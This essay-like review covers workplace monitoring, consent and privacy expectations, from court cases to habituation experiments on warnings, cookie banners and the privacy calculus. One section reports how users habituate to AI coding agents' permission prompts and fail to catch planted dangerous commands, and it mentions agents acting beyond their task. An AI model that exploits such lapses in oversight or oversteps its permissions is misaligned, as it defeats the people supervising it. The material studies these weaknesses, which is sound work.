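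The point about commuting seems right, but the general reply depends on several conditions in the labour market. The worker has to know about the monitoring before she takes the job, or she cannot ask for more money because of it. Comparable jobs without monitoring must be within her reach, and she must be able to move to one without giving up too much in seniority, health insurance or visa status. Employers also have to pay more for monitored jobs, which is less likely where only a few compete for staff. The engineer in India whom Sum and colleagues interviewed would have struggled to put a price on being monitored by Hubstaff, since he learned what it recorded from YouTube videos.

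Norm drift weakens the reply further. Quitting is a realistic way for a worker to avoid screen recorders if one firm in a city uses them, but not if every firm does, even though her contract and her own employer's practices haven't changed. The Board rejects a similar argument about online services, partly because a competitor may change what it offers. A company that relied on the competitor's offer would have to keep checking the market to know whether its own users' consent was still valid.

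Paying people to accept monitoring is a harder case. The GDPR allows some incentives. The Board sees no detriment when a shopper who withdraws consent loses her personalised discounts and gets the general ones instead. An employer might similarly offer €50 a month for accepting the recorder. In the first year this looks like a bonus. If the employer then holds down basic pay because most staff receive the €50, refusing becomes a pay cut, and the people least able to afford one will be the most likely to agree. Whatever the payment is called, the best evidence that staff can refuse is that some have refused, stayed and later been promoted.

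### Tests that ask what people expect

When nobody has consented, judges often decide how much privacy to protect by asking how much people reasonably expect. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the US Supreme Court ruled against FBI agents who had recorded a man's calls from a closed telephone booth without a warrant. A separate opinion by Justice Harlan supplied the test that courts still use. Under that test, government surveillance counts as a search, and so comes under the Fourth Amendment, if it invades an expectation of privacy that society is prepared to recognise as reasonable.

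The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, but courts apply similar tests throughout the workplace. An employee who sues a private employer for invading her privacy generally has to show that she could reasonably expect privacy and that a reasonable person would find the intrusion highly offensive. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), a plurality of the Supreme Court accepted that office practices and procedures can reduce how much privacy public employees may expect. An employer that announces monitoring therefore helps set the standard a court will use to judge that monitoring.

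### How small intrusions lower the standard

Hartzog and colleagues think tests of this kind are bound to fail. They contrast privacy "nicks", which carry little or no risk of immediate harm, with "chops", which carry a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk. They distinguish the two by how far the technology cuts the cost of surveillance, how sharply it breaks with existing norms, how much power it gives the watcher and how many people it affects.

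Their main example of a chop is Clearview AI, a company that gathered about three billion images from the web and sold police a tool for identifying people by their faces. Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by scanning its owner's face, was barely an intrusion at first, since it encrypts the scan and keeps it on the phone. But it gets people used to having a device scan their faces every day.

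The argument then proceeds as follows:

1. Courts and lawmakers ignore nicks. They look for a concrete injury, which a single nick rarely causes. They treat people who clicked "agree" or went out in public as having waived their privacy. And they examine one person and one act at a time, so they seldom consider the accumulated effect.
2. With nothing to stop them, nicks multiply, and people get used to them or give up resisting.
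3. People come to expect less privacy.
4. A court that asks what people reasonably expect then finds less to protect.
5. Someone introduces a practice that would once have caused an outcry, and it meets little opposition. It becomes the new floor, and nicks start to accumulate from there.

*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) illustrates the fourth step. Police pointed a thermal imager at a house to find out whether someone was growing marijuana inside. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, partly because such devices were not in general public use. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that this protection would fade as the devices spread and the threat to privacy grew.

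Hartzog and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with an example from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's work on slippery slopes. A town buys ordinary street cameras under a policy that most residents support. Some years later, facial recognition has become a cheap upgrade, and opponents struggle to argue against it because the town has already paid for the cameras. This can happen even if nobody cares less about privacy than before. It could happen in an office where nobody had become habituated to monitoring, if the firm had bought software to log web use and the supplier later added screenshots at no charge.

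The rest of the argument is easier to challenge. Hartzog and colleagues present it as a forecast of something people could still prevent, and the second and third steps depend on psychological evidence that is still thin. The fourth step does not always follow either. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that when a new technology greatly expands police power, courts tighten the rules to restore the earlier balance. Hartzog and colleagues believe this cannot work under present law. But in *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, which is at least one adjustment in the direction Kerr describes.

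### Do expectations follow the courts?

The *Riley* decision also gave researchers a chance to test an older objection to *Katz*. In 1979 Richard Posner, later a federal judge, called its standard circular, because whether someone expects privacy depends on what the legal rule is. The Supreme Court raised a similar worry that year in *Smith v. Maryland*. It said that if the government announced on national television that officers would enter homes without warrants, people might stop expecting privacy at home. In that case, the Court said, it would have to ask what they were entitled to expect.

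Judges and scholars repeated the objection for decades without testing it. Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017) tested it in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* with four surveys of US adults. They ran the first survey two weeks before the *Riley* ruling, the second a week after it, and the others about one and two years later. They matched the samples, of 700, 751, 1,399 and 1,294 people, to the census on age, sex and race.

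Participants imagined that police had arrested someone for possessing cocaine or for attempted murder. They then considered eight searches of the person's phone, such as reading all his text messages, and eight physical searches, such as opening his backpack. For each search, they said whether he would reasonably expect the police to do it and whether the police could do it without a warrant. The physical searches served as a control, since *Riley* concerned only phones. Participants also answered questions about other kinds of police surveillance.

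| Measure (higher means more privacy) | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone searches, expectation (1–5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Physical searches, expectation (1–5) | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.40 |
| GPS tracking of a car (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.54 | 3.56 | 3.50 |
| Switching on a suspect's webcam (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.02 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
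| Facial recognition at a stadium (1–5) | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.47 |
| Suspects' emails from their provider (1–5) | Not asked | 3.26 | 2.96 | 3.07 |

Expectations about phones rose by about a fifth of a point in the week after the ruling but were back at their starting level a year later. The rise came entirely from the 40% who reported having heard of the decision, who averaged 3.19, compared with 2.88 for everyone else. By the following year, only 21% reported having heard of it, and their expectations were no higher than other people's. The small changes in expectations about physical searches were not statistically significant.

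This is strong evidence against the quick form of circularity. *Riley* was clear, surprising and on the front pages, so if court rulings readily change what people expect, this one should have. A different method could easily have given the opposite answer. At the end of the last three surveys, Kugler and Strahilevitz told participants what the Court had decided and asked about phones again. Among people who had not known of the ruling, the average rose from 2.83 to 3.67, about four times the increase that followed the real news coverage.

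The surveys are much weaker evidence against the privacy nicks argument, which is about living with devices for years. Kugler and Strahilevitz accept that they cannot rule out a change over five, ten or twenty years. *Riley* also expanded privacy, and people might react differently to a ruling that reduced it. Kugler and Strahilevitz hoped that *Carpenter v. United States*, a case then pending about phone location records, might test this, but in 2018 the Court again ruled for privacy.

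Kugler and Strahilevitz don't expect slow change in expectations to be a serious problem, mainly because most police surveillance is invisible to most people, who cannot get used to what they never see. They also cite older research in which the public still found police examination of bank records highly intrusive, many years after courts had approved it. This reasoning transfers poorly to the office, where a worker whose screen shows a recording icon all day can get used to it. Kugler and Strahilevitz would also measure expectations by the median citizen, whose views the police cannot easily shift by concentrating surveillance on one neighbourhood. A court that asked what a reasonable call-centre agent expects would be relying on the group that employers have monitored most closely.

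In the table, expectations of privacy fell for the webcam, facial recognition and emails held by a provider. Kugler and Strahilevitz treat these falls as further proof that *Riley* had no wider influence, since they went in the opposite direction from the ruling and came too late. The falls are also a small sign of the drift that Hartzog and colleagues fear. The webcam figure dropped by 0.28 of a point in two years. But five other comparison questions, including those on GPS tracking and a camera in a public park, showed no significant change, and two years is a short time. Three falls, five flat results and no rises are compatible with slow drift on some technologies, but they don't establish it.

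Surveys also could not settle whether it is harmful for expectations to change over a generation to reflect new realities. Kugler and Strahilevitz think such a change would be to the public's credit, and that circularity would matter only if opinion moved so fast that consulting it became pointless. Hartzog and colleagues would regard the same slow change as the harm itself.

Stable public opinion about privacy protects people only if judges consult it. Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025) find that few courts have embraced empirical research on privacy expectations in their opinions. A judge who doesn't look at surveys has to rely on her own sense of what is normal, which may be shaped by the same phones and cameras that everyone else is used to.

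### Which rules move with expectations

Besides the *Katz* test, US search law has a test based on property. The Supreme Court applied it in *United States v. Jones* (2012), where police had attached a GPS tracker to a car. *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025) describes lower courts as unsure what this second test means, and argues that it depends on physical intrusion rather than on the law of trespass. Attaching a device to a car is a physical intrusion no matter how used to trackers people are, but the test is of little help against surveillance without physical contact.

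The rules discussed so far differ in the same way:

| Rule | What the answer depends on | Do lower expectations weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment, *Katz* test | Whether society accepts the expectation as reasonable | Yes |
| Fourth Amendment, *Jones* test | Whether the government physically intruded | No |
| US lawsuits for intrusion on privacy | What a reasonable person expects and finds highly offensive | Yes |
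| Federal Act, calls and emails | Whether a party consented or another exception applies | Not directly |
| Federal Act, face-to-face speech | Whether the speaker was justified in expecting no interception | Yes |
| New York notice law | Whether the employer gave notice | No |
| GDPR consent | Whether the person could refuse without detriment, among other conditions | No |
| GDPR legitimate interests | A balance between the employer's interests and the employee's | Partly |

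Outright bans are among the rules that do not change with people's expectations. The entry for calls and emails is "not directly" because of implied consent. The more widely people know that employers monitor email, the more easily a company can argue that its own staff must have known.

The GDPR's standard for consent does not loosen as employees get used to being recorded. The employer must prove that employees can refuse without detriment, and long exposure to recorders does not make that easier to prove. But the "freely given" condition addresses pressure, not habituation, so an employee who agreed out of habit could still have given valid consent.

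The "freely given" requirement pushes most EU employers to rely on legitimate interests, which are a weaker barrier to drift. SCL's *Data Processing at Work* (2017) reports that the regulators' 2017 opinion on data processing at work weighs employers' interests against "the reasonable privacy expectations of employees". A company could therefore argue that staff whose web use has been logged for a decade should expect screenshots too. The European Court of Human Rights limited such arguments in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), where a company had forbidden personal use of its computers and then read an engineer's private messages. The court held that an employer may restrict private social life at work as far as necessary, but that its instructions cannot reduce it to zero.

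## Whether people still read what they agree to

The GDPR requires consent to be informed, and American courts limit implied consent to the monitoring a person knew about. An employer that cites 380 clicks as consent therefore assumes that staff read the request. The best experiments on reading studied security warnings, cookie banners and AI agents' permission requests rather than employers' recorders, so they are only indirect evidence about those clicks. But they show that people can stop heeding a request within weeks while still caring about what it asks for.

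### Three reasons for not reading

Someone who clicks "agree" without reading may be habituated to such requests. She may also be tired, or have decided that reading isn't worth her time. The click looks the same in each case, so researchers need to know whether she reads the prompt after a break and after its appearance changes.

| Why she doesn't read | After a day without the prompt | When the prompt looks different |
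|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention partly recovers | Attention returns |
| Fatigue | Attention recovers | Attention stays low |
| A decision not to read | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

The table is simplified, since one person can have all three reasons at once. Rest helps with both habituation and fatigue, so overnight recovery doesn't show which one a person had. But a tired person responds less to everything, including things she has never seen, while a habituated person responds less only to what is familiar. A decision not to read is more stable than either. Suppose a user has concluded that software licences are unintelligible and that she needs the program anyway. Her reasoning holds whether she is rested or tired, and a red border around the licence gives her no reason to reconsider.

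Vance, Jenkins and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). A habit is an action set off by a cue, such as clicking "OK" whenever a box appears, while habituation is a loss of attention that happens earlier and without the person noticing. Surveys that ask people whether they read requests carefully will therefore tend to overstate how much they read.

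### Five days in a scanner, three weeks on a phone

Attention to repeated warnings fades quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning. That study covered single sessions, so Vance and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, followed people for a working week.

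Fifteen young adults spent about half an hour a day in a scanner, looking at 260 images while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Twenty security warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another twenty appeared just as often but changed each time, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The rest were pictures of ordinary software, some new each day. The new pictures were a check on fatigue, because participants who were just tired would have responded less to them too.

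Participants' eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Their attention recovered only partly overnight. The scans showed this recovery on most days but not on the fifth. Participants lost interest in the changing warnings more slowly than in the fixed ones, but their attention to the changing warnings recovered no more overnight.

Nobody outside a laboratory sees 160 warnings in half an hour, and someone can glance at a familiar warning and still obey it. For their second experiment, Vance and colleagues therefore measured obedience, using 102 students and their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Before each installation, they saw a list of the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had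 told them to reject any app that asked to do one of four things:

- charge purchases to their credit card;
- delete their photos;
- record from the microphone at any time;
- sell their browsing data.

The students had passed a quiz on these rules, and under the instructions they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. They saw fewer than five permission lists a day on average.

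At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose permission list always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose list kept changing its appearance rejected 76%. Both groups were more likely to reject a risky app after a break of a day or more. In a survey at the end, the students rated their concern about the four risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for harmless ones. They still minded apps using the microphone, so their later acceptances do not show a change of preference.

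Another possible explanation is that the students may have learned that the warnings were empty, because none of the risky apps did any harm. As Vance and colleagues reply, this was equally true for both groups, so the changing appearance must have caused the 21-point gap between them at the end. But the 11-point fall among students who saw changing lists could reflect either habituation or the lack of consequences. The experiment also stopped after three weeks, so it can't show whether a changing appearance still helps after six months.

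People who are used to a request can also miss a change in what it says. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. If an employer adds a sentence about scoring performance to a notice that staff dismiss every morning, few of them are likely to see it.

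### Agreeing to whatever looks like a licence

People may carry habituation from one kind of request to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested this in a field experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They varied three features of a consent dialog to produce 12 versions (a 2 x 2 x 3 design).

Findings in social psychology suggest that people agree more often when a request is polite and reminds them that they may refuse. In Böhme and Köpsell's experiment, polite wording and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made users less likely to consent. They attribute this to the licence agreements that people have to accept before a program will run. The more a dialog resembled one of these agreements, the more readily users accepted it without thinking. Their data suggest that politeness does increase consent slightly, but not enough to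 offset the loss of automatic acceptance.

To separate thoughtful answers from automatic ones, the researchers looked at how long each user took to respond and whether the user opened the online help. Response time is a crude measure, because someone who already understands the request can answer well in two seconds, while someone who leaves the computer can take minutes without thinking about it. The link to past licences is also inferred from how common they are, rather than from a record of what each user had clicked through before. Still, it is hard to see why people who were reading the request would agree less often because it was polite.

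If the same holds at work, the employer with 400 staff could probably have got more than 380 of them to agree by making the request look like a software licence, and fewer by writing "I choose to take part" on the button. Agreement to the second version would be better evidence of consent, even though fewer people would give it.

### What cookie banners show about design

Cookie banners are the consent requests people see most often, and researchers have run large experiments on them. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) examined 1,000 banners from popular websites in the EU. More than half (57%) steered visitors towards accepting, for example by highlighting one button or ticking boxes in advance. Only about 3% clearly showed a choice between accepting and declining.

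They then tested their own banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site between November 2018 and March 2019. Visitors were most likely to respond to a banner at the bottom left of the screen, mainly because of the content it covered. Adding a link to the privacy policy did not change how many responded. Visitors accepted more often when the banner nudged them to, and declined more often when it offered more choices. When no boxes were ticked in advance, fewer than 0.1% allowed cookies for every purpose. In a follow-up survey, visitors commonly said they had agreed because they believed the site would not work otherwise.

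Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) found a very different acceptance rate in *Designing Consent*, with people accepting all cookies more than half the time even without manipulative design. Their participants had installed a browser extension that randomly changed the banners on the sites they visited. An earlier draft, *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (2024), reports that hiding the options behind an extra click was the most effective way to change people's choices.

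The two consent rates, fewer than one in a thousand and more than one in two, cannot both be the share of people who want tracking. The lower rate partly reflects people who ignored the banner, which didn't block the page and allowed no tracking unless they responded. The higher rate may include many people who clicked whatever made the banner disappear. A consent rate is hard to interpret without knowing what happened to people who did nothing and how many clicks it took to refuse.

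These results don't measure habituation. Visitors to the German site had probably seen about as many banners elsewhere whichever version they saw, so past exposure can't explain the differences between versions. To measure habituation, researchers have to show the same person the same prompt repeatedly, as Vance and colleagues did. Habituation and banner design probably reinforce each other, because a pre-ticked box works best on someone who doesn't look at it.

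One way to check whether people read a consent dialog is to ask them afterwards what they chose. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) tested dialogs with and without a highlighted default button on 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw the default button agreed to more purposes, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often. An employer could run the same check by asking the 380 a day later what the recorder captures.

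### Permission requests from AI agents

A coding agent may ask permission before it runs a command, changes a file or opens something outside its working folder. A long session can involve hundreds of these requests. The user's answers matter for monitoring as well as security, because they affect whose files and messages end up in the record of the agent's work.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't show carelessness. If only 3% of requests deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% as well. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work, so they are evidently willing to say no to it. (Plans also leave more room for disagreement than a command to list the files in a folder.)

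Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. The default at the time was to approve each action by hand, so part of the increase may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. Part may also come from selection, since people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to stay.

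Developers give mixed accounts of whether they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people tend not to notice their own habituation. One interviewee thought that constant approvals defeated the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

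### Earned trust or inattention

An increase in approvals does not necessarily mean that people are thinking less. Someone who has watched an agent run 500 commands without damage has learned something about the risk of the next one, so checking less can be reasonable, just as it can be reasonable to stop rereading every email a reliable colleague sends on your behalf. Habituation differs because it involves no new information about harm.

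Some of the usage data fit this reading. Users interrupt Claude Code more often as they gain experience, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, people who knew more about their task let the agent do more per instruction and succeeded more often. But knowing the task is different from having used the agent for a long time, and Claude rated both the expertise and the success.

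Developers also say they relax more about some requests than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. If people behave as they say, they could approve most requests and still decide carefully about the few that matter.

The most direct way to check whether people read permission prompts is to include one that anyone paying attention should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Trust in the agent is a poor explanation for these low rates, since a tester who trusted the agent but read the command should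 still have refused.

The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the testers were not working on their own code and so had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, because it was replacing it with an automated check when it published the result. The drop within a session could reflect fatigue as much as habituation, since the experiment had no equivalent of the new pictures in the scanner to help tell them apart. But a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that careful reading can hardly have been common.

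An independent experiment supports the same conclusion. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, people explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent went beyond its task.

Code review offers evidence over a longer period. When an agent proposes a change to a shared project, a human reviewer usually decides whether to accept it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed, over about seven months, 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had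 not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains this, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But I would expect the same pattern if the agents' code had improved, since better code gives a reviewer less to comment on.

The better evidence is that approval tracked each reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, although the two rise together for any one person and are hard to separate. The researchers did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved, and they acknowledge that if it did, the extra approvals could be rational.

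Reading a request carefully is not always enough to spot a problem with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to escape the constant prompts. In 31, the prompt lacked information users needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine and shows only the script's name, not the commands inside it that could delete or copy files, so even a careful user would approve it.

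## How people weigh privacy against benefits, and why the starting point matters

The privacy calculus, the most widely used theory of how people decide whether to disclose data, holds that they do so when they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. People who defend monitoring by pointing to consent can use this theory, because it implies that a worker who agrees to have her screen recorded has judged the exchange worth it. The theory predicts some of what people do, but similar people make opposite choices about the same exchange depending on whether they start out with privacy or without it.

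### The calculus as an inequality

Robert Laufer and Maxine Wolfe introduced the idea in 1977 to explain disclosure offline. In its simplest form, a person accepts if

B > R

where B is the benefit she expects and R is the risk, which depends on how likely she thinks misuse is and how much it would hurt her. For example, a worker may accept a screen recorder because it lets her work from home (a large B) and she thinks nobody looks at the recordings (a small R).

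Trust and perceived control can change the result, mainly by lowering R. Culnan and Armstrong (1999), in *Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust*, studied whether customers would let companies build profiles from their personal information. When companies explicitly told customers that they followed fair information practices, privacy concerns no longer distinguished customers who agreed from those who refused. Dinev and Hart (2006), in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, found in data from 369 people that privacy concerns discouraged online purchases, but that trust in the internet and personal interest in using it could together outweigh the perceived risk.

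An employer can gain this trust, and so lower R, by handling recordings carefully or just by appearing to.

Researchers can't observe B or R directly, so they ask people to rate statements about benefits, risks, trust and control. They then estimate an equation such as

willingness = a + b × benefit − c × risk + d × trust + e × control

The weights b to e describe how strongly each rating is associated with willingness across many people. Structural equation models, which Dinev and Hart used, estimate several such equations together, so they can also include effects such as risk lowering trust. None of this shows that anyone did a calculation in their head. *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 studies of the privacy calculus, also reports the criticism that the standard equations include benefit and risk as separate influences, although the theory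 is about the difference between them.

### A survey of workers with trackers

Brinson, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring*, applied the privacy calculus to bossware. In January 2023 they surveyed 633 US adults who said their employers monitored them through both keyboards and cameras. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, statements about the risks of monitoring, its benefits (such as being allowed to work remotely), their trust in their managers and their attitude to monitoring.

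Workers who trusted their managers more viewed monitoring more favourably. A worker one standard deviation higher in trust scored about 0.37 of a standard deviation higher in attitude (the model's coefficient for trust), holding constant reactance, the urge to push back when one's freedom seems threatened. Workers higher in reactance viewed monitoring less favourably, with a coefficient of −0.20. The model accounted for 21.7% of the variation in attitudes, leaving most of it unexplained.

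Brinson and colleagues conclude that trust can counter the negative effects of monitoring. Their figures make me doubt that it does so as well as the coefficients suggest. Privacy concern correlated more strongly with attitude (−0.52) than trust did (0.43), but in their model, concern affects attitude only through reactance. They also measured reactance with statements about work in general, such as becoming angry when one's freedom of choice is restricted.

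The data on cameras have a more basic problem. The average answers to the camera questions are between about 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale that starts at 1. The data file probably recorded unanswered questions as zeros, in which case most respondents didn't answer them. That would also explain why people who rated the camera's risks higher also rated its benefits higher, with a correlation of 0.81. The survey's results on trust and privacy concern don't have this problem, but its results on risks and benefits, which are central to the calculus, deserve little weight.

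### Assistants and other people's data

Studies of AI assistants mostly compare the privacy risks people perceive with the benefits they perceive. *Privacy by Voice*, a study of young people and voice assistants, lists always-on microphones, continuous recording and sharing with third parties among the risks, and convenience and personalised recommendations among the benefits. *From Framework to Practice* (2026) asks young people to rate, on a five-point scale, how much the assistants save them time and effort and how concerned they are about the amount of personal information the assistants collect. *LLMs for health* (2026) applies the comparison to health chatbots, predicting that people who see more benefit will disclose more about their health and people who see more risk will disclose less. It cites earlier work by Meng and Liu, in which people with positive experiences of chatbots were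 more willing to disclose.

Good experiences with a chatbot may teach someone that it is safe, or they may just make her stop thinking about the risk. *Privacy by Voice* (2026) notes that talking to voice assistants has become so routine that people can overlook the risks. In the inequality, an overlooked risk looks the same as one she has checked and found to be small. Her answers could therefore fit the calculus perfectly even if habituation was part of the reason she rated the risk as low.

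The calculus also largely leaves out bystanders. Peng and colleagues reviewed 119 studies, and none examined people disclosing information about someone else. But an assistant that reads a user's screen also reads her colleagues' messages. They bear part of the risk while she gets the benefit, so we can't infer from her acceptance whether the exchange is worth it for them.

### Why people prefer an algorithm to a person

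Workers may also weigh monitoring differently depending on who or what is watching. In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) argue that people dislike human observers because they fear being judged, and that this fear makes them feel less free in how they act.

In their first experiment, 117 students expected to take a test in a laboratory while an app tracked their behaviour and sent them feedback. They could choose a version run entirely by an algorithm or one in which a human analyst examined the data. Both versions tracked the same behaviour, and the researchers described them as equally good at improving performance. Most students (79.4%) chose the algorithm.

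In the second experiment, 215 MBA students considered two imaginary job offers in the same city and industry, with the same pay and benefits. Both companies used badges to track employees' social interactions, but an algorithm controlled the badges at one company and an analyst at the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their likelihood of accepting at 3.54 on average with the algorithm and 2.66 with the analyst. They expected to worry less about being judged by the algorithm and to feel more autonomous, and these two expectations statistically accounted for part of the preference. Across five experiments with 3,499 participants, the preference persisted when the researchers varied the purpose of the tracking, the participant's relation to the human tracker and the type of behaviour tracked.

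This is good evidence that people prefer algorithmic tracking to human tracking, but weaker evidence that they accept it. Both job ratings were below the midpoint of the scale. When Raveendhran and Fast repeated the experiment with a third company that did no tracking, participants preferred that company to the other two. An employer that offered only the two kinds of tracking could find that most staff chose the algorithmic kind without learning that they would have preferred no tracking.

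The preference also depends on who people think will see the results, and they may be wrong. Each flag from the customer support worker's anger-detecting software brought in a supervisor. If a worker agrees to a screen recorder because she thinks only software will see the recordings, but her manager then receives a weekly score with screenshots, her consent was not informed.

### Is the privacy paradox real?

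Researchers have long argued about the privacy paradox, the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how readily they give up their data. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, describes an experiment in which nearly 90% of participants said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. In another, shoppers chose between two stores that differed only in the information they asked for and, in some cases, price. They tended to buy from the cheaper store even if it asked for more data, and showed no preference when prices were equal.

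Peng and colleagues suggest that much of the privacy paradox comes from asking about one kind of privacy and observing another, rather than from people placing little value on privacy. For example, a researcher may ask whether someone worries about companies collecting her data and then look at what she tells her friends. Of the 24 studies in their review that found no significant link between perceived costs and disclosure, 16 had this mismatch, compared with 25 of the 95 that did find a link. This makes the paradox look smaller, but many of the studies asked only what people intended to disclose, which doesn't always match what they do.

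Cofone accepts that people who care about privacy give up data, and asks why. A common explanation is that they give in to temptation, because the reward comes now and the harm comes later, and then regret it. Cofone thinks they may instead be responding sensibly to not knowing what will happen to their data. These explanations predict different behaviour. Someone who fears temptation will want to commit herself in advance, like a person who leaves her credit cards at home when she goes to a casino, whereas someone who is unsure about the risk will want to keep her options open until she knows more.

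Cofone tested this with 357 people, who could have a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 voucher if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink. They could decide immediately or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. The vouchers arrived on the same date either way. In one version, waiting reduced the value of the vouchers by $1. Overall, participants favoured keeping their options open over committing, as the uncertainty explanation predicts.

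A favourite drink is among the most harmless kinds of personal data, and nobody's job depended on the answer. But if people also agree to recorders because they can't yet tell what the recordings will lead to, being able to withdraw later matters more than a better-worded consent form on the first day.

### The gift-card experiment

Starting points pose a harder problem for the idea that people weigh privacy against benefits. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested this at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, where 349 women took a short survey in return for a gift card. One card was worth $10 and was anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers would link the shopper's name to what she bought, so choosing anonymity meant giving up $2.

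Some shoppers received the anonymous card and others the identified card, and both groups could swap for the other card. Two more groups started without a card and chose between the two, differing only in which card they read about first. Since all four groups had the same two options, the simple calculus predicts that about the same share of each would choose the anonymous card.

| How the shopper started | Ended with the anonymous $10 card |
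|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card | 37 of 71 (52.1%) |
| Chose freely, read about the anonymous card first | 35 of 83 (42.2%) |
| Chose freely, read about the identified card first | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Received the identified card | 6 of 62 (9.7%) |

Shoppers who started with an anonymous card were five times as likely to end up with one as those who had to give up $2 to get one. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because when a fifth group could choose a card that was both anonymous and worth more, 95.7% took it. Swapping was also easy, since both bins of cards were within reach.

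Acquisti and colleagues favour an explanation based on loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Whether a change counts as a loss depends on the reference point, the situation a person starts from. A shopper holding the anonymous card would lose her anonymity by swapping, while a shopper holding the identified card would lose $2.

To compare privacy with other goods, the researchers assumed that anonymity was worth $2 to everyone who chose it and nothing to everyone else. Its average value was then $1.04 among shoppers who started with anonymity and $0.19 among those who started without it. The ratio is about 5.5, compared with an average of 2.9 for ordinary private goods in earlier research. The 5.5 is rough because someone who turned down $2 might also have turned down $50.

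To judge consent, I find it more useful to divide the shoppers into groups. Assume that no shopper would choose anonymity only if she started without it. The percentages then imply that about 10% would choose anonymity from either starting point and about 48% would take the extra $2 from either. The remaining 42% would keep whichever card the researchers gave them, so their final choices reflect their starting point.

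The experiment shows that the starting point can determine what a large minority of people choose. The effect appeared within minutes, before anyone could have become habituated to anything. More than half of the shoppers would apparently have chosen the same way from either start, though that share might be larger or smaller with more at stake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the experiment as the cleanest demonstration that consent under laws such as the GDPR wrongly assumes people make stable, informed and rational decisions about their data, but a $2 difference in a mall is too little evidence for that conclusion.

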